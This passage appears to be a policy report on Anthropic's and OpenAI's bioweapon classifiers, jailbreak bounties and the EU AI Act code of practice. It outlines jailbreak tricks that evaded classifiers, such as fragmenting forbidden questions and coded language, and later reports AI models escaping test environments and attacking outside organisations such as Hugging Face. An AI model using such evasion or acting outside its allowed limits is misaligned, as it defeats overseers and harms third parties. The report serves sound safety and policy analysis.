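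The team then gave the constitution to a version of Claude that hadn't been trained to refuse requests, and had it write large numbers of questions and answers in every category. They translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks. They then added harmless material from contractors and trained two classifiers on the combined data. With this method, developers can cover a new danger by revising the constitution and retraining the classifiers, without collecting real examples of people planning attacks.

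One classifier checks the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. The other checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Users therefore don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked before they can start reading.

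A stricter setting for that limit blocks more harmful content but also refuses more harmless requests. The team's first prototype held up well when outsiders attacked it, but it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then expanded the list of harmless topics, adjusted the limits and trained on more varied data, which cut the refusal rate to about 1.74% under the same broad CBRN rules. They also built a version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with machine-generated jailbreaks. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time against the guarded model.

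### Reading both sides of the conversation

Some attacks could get past both classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a forbidden question in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt, and others who persuaded the model to answer in coded language, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless to the classifier checking it. These tricks also make the model less capable. In one test Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of hard science questions correctly, but only 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a trick that weakens the model even less.

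They replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges each part of the answer together with the question that produced it. Used alone, the exchange classifier was harder to fool than the earlier pair of classifiers, but it took 50% more compute to run.

To reduce computation, they added a first-stage classifier that uses less of it. This classifier reads all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive one instead of refusing them. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation and the user never notices it, so the first stage can flag exchanges on weaker suspicion. In the first version of this design, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the design cut the exchange classifier's computation by a factor of 5.4. The first stage accounted for about 77% of what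 remained, because it had to read everything.

The final design therefore replaces that first stage with a probe. At every step, a language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which are normally discarded after use. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds up the results. The total indicates how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate small model needs roughly 8 billion, about 20,000 times as many.

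Training a probe to work mid-sentence takes some care because the training data label whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score an exchange before it is finished. Suppose two conversations open identically and only one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for the shared opening, even though it is harmless. The researchers instead weighted the training toward the points where the probe scored harm as most likely, so it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm.

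When the probe flags an exchange, the system combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the larger classifier's, weighted 0.45. The combination performs better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI had used two tiers earlier. But OpenAI's first tier checks whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of harm. A biologist's routine question would therefore almost always reach OpenAI's second tier, but might not reach Anthropic's.

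### What the classifiers cost

The published figures for extra compute fall from 23.7% in early 2025 to about 1% a year later, but they have different baselines, and some describe systems that Anthropic didn't deploy.

| Figure | What it measures | Measured against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% more compute | Chemical-weapons classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The same model without classifiers | Sharma and colleagues |
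| 0.38 points more refusals | The same classifiers, on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | The same model without classifiers | Sharma and colleagues |
| 0.05% of queries refused | The 2026 system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | All queries in that traffic | Cunningham and colleagues |
| 40-fold saving in compute | The 2026 system | The exchange classifier used alone | Cunningham and colleagues |
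| About 1% more compute | The 2026 system, if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic | The cost of running the model | Anthropic |
| Close to 5% of inference costs | Bioweapon classifiers on some models, January 2026 | The total cost of running those models | Amodei |

The 23.7% is an estimate for a research system that covered chemical weapons. The classifiers that Anthropic switched on with Opus 4 covered biological weapons, and the company described their overhead only as "moderate". It also said that they were smaller than the classifiers in an earlier public test and aimed for fewer false positives, which might make them easier to break.

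The 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, the design that uses the most. If the older pair of classifiers uses 100 units of compute, the exchange classifier uses 150 and the final system uses 3.5. The saving over the older pair is therefore a little under 29-fold.

The new system reduces refusals by less than Anthropic's figure of 87% suggests. That figure compares 0.38% for the older system with 0.05% for the new one, but the 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model, about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and wasn't statistically significant. In Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison, their own version of the older system has a refusal rate of 0.073%, so the new system refuses about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, under 0.04%, but needed far more compute.

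Averages over all traffic also understate how much the classifiers hinder scientists. A rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million queries, and few of those will go to people asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

Amodei's 5% is hard to reconcile with the 1% that Anthropic published in the same month. The size of the guarded model may explain part of the difference, because the same classifier adds a larger share to the cost of running a cheap model than an expensive one like Opus 4. Amodei may also have been thinking of older classifiers. The 23.7% overhead from 2025 would be about 19% of the total cost, so 5% would still be a considerable fall.

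### Whether the frameworks caused the spending

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and that it had built the classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard. Documents from the time support this. Sharma and colleagues noted in their paper that they did the work under the policy's commitments, months before any model needed it. The policy made the safeguards a condition of releasing a model that needed them, so a delay in building the classifiers would have delayed the launch.

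The less visible parts of the work are perhaps better evidence that the standard made a difference. Anthropic had to run the same classifiers when other companies sold access to Claude on their platforms, vet customers who asked for exemptions, and prepare to patch new jailbreaks within days. It matched each measure to a specific requirement in the standard. Without a written rule, a busy company could easily have put off such tedious work, which wins little publicity.

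Anthropic told Perrigo that the policy also gave it an economic incentive to finish safeguards on time, since it would lose customers if it couldn't release new models. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year at the time. This incentive is largely compatible with the company's own explanation, because the policy is what made unfinished safeguards expensive. But much depends on the company's willingness to be bound by the policy, since Perrigo pointed out that breaking it carried no penalty beyond possible damage to Anthropic's reputation.

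The commercial pressure that got the classifiers finished on time probably also limited their scope. Perrigo reported that Anthropic had tried to keep the safeguards from making Claude less useful than its rivals, and Kaplan linked this to their narrow focus on the worst pathogens.

Legal duties explain less of Anthropic's decision, because the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both came after Opus 4, and Congress had passed no law on the subject. Anthropic may have feared lawsuits after an attack, and it hoped its policy would influence future laws, but neither motive required it to build these particular classifiers by May 2025.

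Both companies might have acted out of concern about bioweapons even without their frameworks, and this alternative is the hardest to rule out. OpenAI was running safeguards on o3 before its framework required them, and said that its preparations for ChatGPT agent built on more than a year of work. Anthropic committed to protecting Opus 4 before it had the test results. These early steps could also show the frameworks working as intended, since a company that sees a threshold coming should prepare for it. The most plausible account is that the concern came first and the frameworks then made acting on it a condition of release, with a deadline. The frameworks probably had more effect on the timing and thoroughness of the classifiers than on whether the companies built any.

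It is doubtful that this would fully carry over to more expensive safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) argues that the older policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds, because doing so would trigger very expensive measures or even a pause. Anthropic did not act on that incentive with Opus 4, but by its own account those safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

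### Rivals who could drop their classifiers

Even a modest cost may be hard to sustain if competitors don't pay it. Amodei wrote that the classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, that only some other companies had them, and that nothing required a company to keep them. He feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing its classifiers whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all remove them.

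The underlying problem is that a company pays the whole cost of its safeguards but receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that classifiers cost a developer $50 million a year and lower the expected annual damage from biological attacks by $1 billion. If the developer would bear 1% of that damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the classifiers save it $10 million a year. The company therefore loses $40 million a year on classifiers that benefit the public far more than they cost.

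One company dropping its classifiers could also lead others to do the same. Attackers can turn to that company's model, which leaves the remaining companies with less reason to keep paying for their classifiers.

Amodei did not name any company that had removed its classifiers. The 2026 design makes removal less tempting because the classifiers account for only 1% of running costs, and a company might well decide that the saving isn't worth the embarrassment of being caught. But classifiers can still lose a company customers, however little they cost to run, because a biologist whose question is refused can go to a competitor that answers it.

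Amodei thought voluntary industry standards and outside testing might help, but that governments would ultimately need to act. He wanted them to start by requiring transparency, and suggested that the time for targeted legislation on bioweapons might be close.

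## 2024 to 2026: Bounties for biological jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI also pay outsiders to attack their biological safeguards, through programmes called jailbreak bounties. In August 2024, when Anthropic announced its first bounty for universal jailbreaks, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. By July 2026 both companies had standing programmes for biological jailbreaks, with top prizes of $45,000 at Anthropic and $50,000 at OpenAI.

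### One prompt for every question

In an ordinary bug bounty, a software company pays people who report security flaws in its products, usually according to how serious each flaw is. These programmes are often open to anyone, but biological jailbreak bounties are more restrictive. The developer vets applicants and has them sign a secrecy agreement, which at OpenAI covers every prompt, answer and message. It then gives them a fixed set of harmful questions, usually five to ten, and pays the top prize only for a universal jailbreak.

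OpenAI's prizes show that it values a universal jailbreak more than a collection of narrower ones. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions. A team that needed several prompts to get the same answers could win $10,000.

A novice would need many answers to make a weapon and, as Sharma and colleagues point out, couldn't check whether they were right. The researchers illustrate the difficulty with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester's results. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This treats the steps as independent. A prompt that works on one question is probably more likely to work on the next, so the true chance would be higher.

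The rule also affects what participants look for. The bounty pays little or nothing for a single shocking answer, even one a reporter would write about, and far more for an attack that works on question after question. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic later strengthened this incentive by raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks, cutting them for narrower attacks, and adding a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least three-quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give.

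### Anthropic's first programme and public demonstration

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards that the company hadn't yet released. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic had a Claude model score their applications for effort, skill and ethics. The company invited 405 people, and 183 of them actively participated.

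Over two months, these participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task. The range is about 3,200 to 7,400 hours, which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". They submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but it benefited from a fault in how Anthropic had installed the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the highest-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the safeguards.

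But this prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for commercial use. Anthropic then tested a more practical version in public. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 of them got past at least one question. Those 339 spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

The safeguards held for five days. In the last two days, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. The company had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 midway through the week, and it paid the four a total of $55,000 and named them. Each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, according to Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025.

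The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether each answer was good enough, whereas an attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have patched them.

### Testing the classifiers that customers use

In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran an invitation-only bounty on the classifiers it was about to deploy. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal CBRN jailbreak of a guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The programme closed on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new one on Opus 4. In its safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that the bounty and other red-teaming had found several working methods, most of which produced much poorer answers than an unguarded model. It didn't say how many came from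 the bounty or what it paid for them.

The Opus 4 programme became permanent. By February 2026 it used eight biological questions and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month. Anthropic gives participants free access to a guarded model and trains on their attempts, so even failed attacks can help improve the classifiers. The company generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying significantly changed classifiers.

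Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs that Anthropic tested this way. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the older pair of classifiers in 695,000 attempts, and one for the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. They found none for the 2026 system in 198,000 attempts, which took about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty broke an intermediate version, as described in the first section.

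The 2026 system also faced far fewer attempts than the older pair. If it had been as easy to break, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with roughly a one in three chance of none. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is slightly stronger evidence, because the older rate would have produced 3.7 and participants found one. Anthropic also made the later tests more demanding by raising the top prize to $35,000 and letting participants practise on earlier questions. The new system is probably harder to break, but these results alone don't show by how much.

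### How quickly Anthropic fixes what people find

A bounty reduces risk only if the developer fixes what participants report. Anthropic has a language model write many variations on a reported jailbreak, then retrains the classifier on them. In a test on data from the first programme, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could take days.

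After the fix, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought it could reverse much of this increase by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

Repairs have been slower than this test suggests. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks it knew of from the bounty and outside red-teaming, but that the work had taken longer than it had hoped. It didn't publish the repair times. It also said that it worries most about universal jailbreaks an attacker could find with an internet search, and that it knew of none for these classifiers.

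### OpenAI's four announcements

OpenAI began testing under its first biological bounty on 29 July 2025, 12 days after it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5, which was also already released, and added a requirement that the winning prompt not trigger the company's moderation. Results from either round could improve the safeguards later, but they came too late to inform the release decisions.

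OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, as heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reported. Before testing ended, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

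None of these announcements gives the number of participants or reports a winner, a payment or a fix, so OpenAI's reason for raising the prize is unclear. Too few good researchers may have applied, or successful ones may have persuaded the company that a universal jailbreak was worth more.

| Programme | Questions | Top prize | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announced August 2024 | 10, CBRN | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak; $95,000 paid |
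| Anthropic demonstration, February 2025 | 8, chemical | $20,000 | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | CBRN, number not announced | $25,000 | No separate figures |
| Anthropic standing programme, as of February 2026 | 8, biological | $45,000 | Over 100 active participants a month; all but the latest find fixed |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 | None in its announcements |
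| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 | None in its announcements |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5, biological | $25,000, later $50,000 | None in its announcements |
| OpenAI standing programme, July 2026 | Biological, number not announced | $50,000 | None in its announcements |

### Are the prizes large enough?

The prizes are modest compared with the companies' other spending. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bounty for ordinary security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, reserved for exceptional critical findings. Four months later, it offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that could help someone make a biological weapon.

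Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a skilled participant who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn about $520 an hour, but only a winner earns that much. The $95,000 from the first programme averages about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours, and the $55,000 from the demonstration averages about $15 an hour for the 339 people who got past at least one question. A professional deciding whether to enter would have to weigh the prize against a high chance of winning little.

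A bounty does less for safety if criminals pay more for jailbreaks. Anthropic accepts this, and it hires firms to watch black markets for signs of such sales. As of February 2026, those firms had found no universal jailbreaks in the private spaces they had tried to enter, though Anthropic conceded that they might have failed to get into the right ones. Anthropic raised its top prize from $15,000 to $45,000 within 18 months, which suggests that it is willing to adjust what it pays.

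### Who takes part, and what they may say

Selection probably leaves out some people who could break the safeguards. A developer has good reason not to invite strangers to extract weapons information. Anthropic screened applicants for ethical judgement as well as skill, but attackers won't have gone through that screening. Participants in the public demonstration found a universal jailbreak within a week, while the selected group had found none in two months. The comparison is loose because the classifiers and questions differed, but it gives some support to opening contests more widely when the questions are safe enough.

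Other testers partly fill this gap. Anthropic says that government red-teamers found vulnerabilities in its classifiers both before and after deployment. But a jailbreak bounty tests whether people can beat a classifier, so it won't reveal that the classifier is switched off somewhere else. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including one that was running without blocking biological classifiers. An outside tip alerted Anthropic in April 2026.

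Keeping the prompts secret is easier to defend than keeping the results secret. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Publishing the number of participants, the sums paid and the time taken to fix each find would help them much less, and Anthropic has published some of these figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether nobody won a bounty or several people did. Secrecy also makes the low average pay harder to accept, since security researchers often work partly for the recognition that publishing brings.

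### Harms that need only one answer

Companies that offer prizes for universal jailbreaks also give a little credit for partial success. Anthropic paid the first $95,000 for partial results, except for nearly $3,000 for surveys about participants' hours. Anthropic says that paying for narrower jailbreaks keeps people interested and encourages testing. OpenAI may also make smaller awards at its discretion.

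The rule suits many of the harms in the news poorly. A chatbot that encourages one person to commit suicide can do irreparable damage in a single conversation, even if the same prompt would fail on seven other questions. A bounty for that sort of failure would have to pay for single answers, and perhaps for failures that occur without a jailbreak. OpenAI has a separate Safety Bug Bounty, so its biological programme need not cover everything. But the case for universality depends on how people make weapons, so it is no reason to dismiss single harmful answers elsewhere.

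### What the bounties added

The bounties directed outside effort toward testing safeguards against a severe harm. In the first programme and the public demonstration, Anthropic paid $150,000 for roughly 8,400 hours of work from people skilled enough to make the tests useful. Hiring them would probably have cost much more. Without the prizes, some of them might have spent that time on jailbreaks that were more eye-catching but less dangerous.

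There is much less evidence that the bounties enlarged the companies' own safety budgets. The $150,000 is less than 0.01% of the $2 billion a year that Claude was bringing in by May 2025. A developer that paid out $50,000 every month would spend only $600,000 a year on prizes. Staff also have to vet applicants, grade reports and repair the classifiers, but neither company has published what that costs.

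Anthropic would probably have paid for some testing of this kind anyway, because its Responsible Scaling Policy already required red-teaming. The policy also suggests monitoring the response to jailbreak bounties as one way to check that the level 3 safeguards keep working, so the bounty was mostly a cheap way for Anthropic to meet a standard it had already set. OpenAI has published too little to show whether its bounties led it to fix any flaws that its own testers would have missed.

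## July 2025 onward: The EU code on systemic risk

Companies can drop their frameworks and bounties whenever they choose, but in the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had legal duties since August 2025. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from these models. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026.

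### From the AI Act to the code

According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU AI Act gives developers four main duties: to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft and tampering. These duties currently apply to models whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a group that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the Act gives little detail about what counts as adequate testing or how low a risk has to be.

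The code supplies some of that detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that refuses has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. CSET described the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", but Samwald and colleagues wrote that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

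Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Enforcement does not start until 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*.

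### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The code requires signatories to treat four risks as systemic, regardless of their own views. When it appeared, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already covered three of these to some extent, but none had a threshold for the fourth, harmful manipulation.

| Risk in the code | What it covers | Company thresholds in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
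| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents easier or more damaging | All three companies, though OpenAI's covered only biological and chemical weapons |
| Loss of control | People being unable to direct, modify or shut down a model | Related thresholds at all three, such as automated AI research |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | OpenAI and Google |
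| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | None |

For other harms, a signatory must first compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Samwald and colleagues give examples for this list, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The signatory then decides which of the listed risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

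A company could use this test to leave out harms that are common in the news. For example, much weaker models can also produce fake intimate images, so a developer might argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. The EU has separately banned AI systems that generate such images. But the Act's definition counts a model's reach as well as the severity of its effects. A harm that is small in each case could therefore be systemic if it affects enough people, even if it falls below OpenAI's bar for severe harm.

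### How the list narrowed

The code's first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: the four in the final version, automated AI research, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters had dropped automated research as a separate entry and moved discrimination to a second list, of risks for companies to consider.

Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that month. They argued that a code of practice should not narrow what legislators had agreed by making it optional to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, left the drafting process because it thought the code neglected people's access to reliable information. Companies wanted the code to require less, though Meta complained more about the burden of the whole code than about this list.

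The argument for the shorter list is reasonable. Discrimination by a hiring tool doesn't usually depend on the most advanced capabilities, and other EU laws already prohibit it, while few binding rules on bioweapons were aimed at AI developers. But a harm that another law covers can still grow when millions of people use the same model, and the critics were right that a busy company can easily skip an optional assessment. The final version requires companies to follow a process for finding further risks, though the result is largely up to them.

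### The cycle of assessment

A signatory has to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers outside evidence, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards or limits the release, and starts the assessment again.

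For bioweapons, a developer might begin with a scenario in which a novice uses the model to plan an attack. It would test a version with as few safeguards as possible, drawing out the model's abilities with methods at least as good as those a real attacker could use. If the model proved dangerous, the developer could add classifiers, have testers try to get past them, and reassess the remaining risk. Between full assessments, it would run lighter tests at set points and monitor how people use the model.

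The company records this work in two documents. The first is a safety framework, which sets out the levels of risk, the safeguards the company would need at each, and its forecast of when its models will reach the next level. The second is a report on each model, in which the company must justify releasing the model, name the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe the limits of its safeguards. The report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation themselves.

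The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives both documents, but companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny.

### Outside testers and incident deadlines

Signatories generally have to let qualified, independent evaluators test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if they search early for suitable evaluators and can't find any. Evaluators need adequate time, computing power and access, including to a version with few safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

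After release, companies must also give outside evaluators free access for research. A company can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days unless publishing sooner would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's biological bounties, by contrast, require secrecy. The code suggests bounties as one monitoring method, but a company can't meet its duty to outside evaluators through secrecy agreements alone.

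The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, rights or property. Each period begins when the company learns, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that its model was involved.

These rules cover much smaller harms than the four specified risks, including a single death or serious harm to someone's mental health. A chatbot's role in a suicide could come to the AI Office's attention even if the developer had decided that such cases weren't a systemic risk. Signatories also have to look for incidents in media reports and on social media, and an incident can lead to a new risk assessment. News coverage can therefore serve as evidence under the code, but it doesn't determine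 how serious the company must consider the risk to be.

### How the code could move resources

The code comes closer than most company frameworks to requiring a ranking by expected harm. Signatories estimate both probability and severity, and Samwald and colleagues wrote that companies should use both to settle doubts about which risks are systemic. Senior management must oversee whether the people responsible for these risks have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also give its evaluation teams enough time and engineering support to work properly.

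But companies can express their estimates in words. One example in the code is a matrix entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Like OpenAI's bar for severe harm, such an entry can show that a risk deserves attention, but not how much work it deserves compared with a more frequent harm.

The developer also decides what level of risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable levels based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also add a safety margin and explain why its criteria are adequate. CSET thought fixing these levels in advance would keep developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a launch. This is useful, but a developer can still choose lenient levels initially, or revise them later if it explains the change to the AI Office.

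The requirement for state-of-the-art work only partly closes this gap. It applies most clearly to the framework and the evaluations. Safeguards have to be "appropriate" and sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. Samwald and colleagues expect that this will often require at least the state of the art, which they define as going beyond best practice, but a developer can do less if a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk. If one company develops better classifiers, its competitors may therefore find it harder to defend weaker ones, though they could still argue that their models need less protection.

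The code may matter most for keeping existing safeguards in place, such as the bioweapon classifiers that Amodei feared companies would switch off. If a signatory has justified a release partly by its classifiers, switching them off would undermine that justification, so the company would have to reassess the model and update its report first.

The threat of a fine adds to this. In the invented example from the section on classifiers, a developer lost $40 million a year by running classifiers that mostly benefited other people. If its annual turnover were $10 billion, the largest possible fine would be $300 million. Keeping the classifiers would then be cheaper if removing them carried more than about a 13% chance each year of the maximum fine. A smaller fine would have to be more likely to have the same effect, so the incentive depends on how likely the AI Office is to notice and act.

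### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. Companies supplied information, and officials discussed how the companies could better assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission still prefers these talks and uses its formal powers when they aren't enough. The office's capacity is limited. Before the formal powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 people there worked on AI safety.

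The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The Commission did not approach every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some.

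By then, two incidents had drawn attention to the loss of human control over AI. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described AI acting outside human control as one of the risks that had recently drawn public attention.

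In September, Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quoted a Commission spokesman who said it was "high time" for the companies to get their advanced models under control and raised the possibility of a recall. A week later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but not of another incident, which independent researchers had exposed. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

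The disagreement reflects a weakness in the reporting duty. Euractiv noted that the Act doesn't make entirely clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones might not be. A company that reads the duty narrowly could leave out near misses, which are especially useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

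Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk (2026) lists in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

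*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules by 6 December.

Any case will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents, because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code helps the Commission's side, since signatories promised to manage risk during development as well as after release. But it is voluntary and can't extend the law. If the exemption covers internal testing, the Commission will have less influence over a stage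 at which models can already do damage.

### What signatories changed

It is hard to find a safeguard against misuse that exists because of the code. When the Commission published it, Anthropic and OpenAI already had bioweapon safeguards running, and they and Google were testing for dangerous capabilities. In its account of the compliance dialogues, the Commission gives no example of a safeguard that a company added or strengthened as a result.

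The code may have had more effect on how companies treat manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework three months before the code was published, but as a signatory it still has to assess harmful manipulation. Google added an exploratory threshold for manipulation two months after publication, which is consistent with the code having an effect, though Google attributed the threshold to its own research. The code requires both companies to consider a harm that companies had ranked below bioweapons or had found hard to measure, so its influence isn't limited to weapons risks.

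The reporting rules have had a clearer effect. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, and without the law it would have had little reason to do so in that form. In September 2026, OpenAI also announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster. By then it faced critical news coverage, public warnings from current and former employees of AI companies, and pressure from the Commission, so the framework can't be attributed to the code alone.

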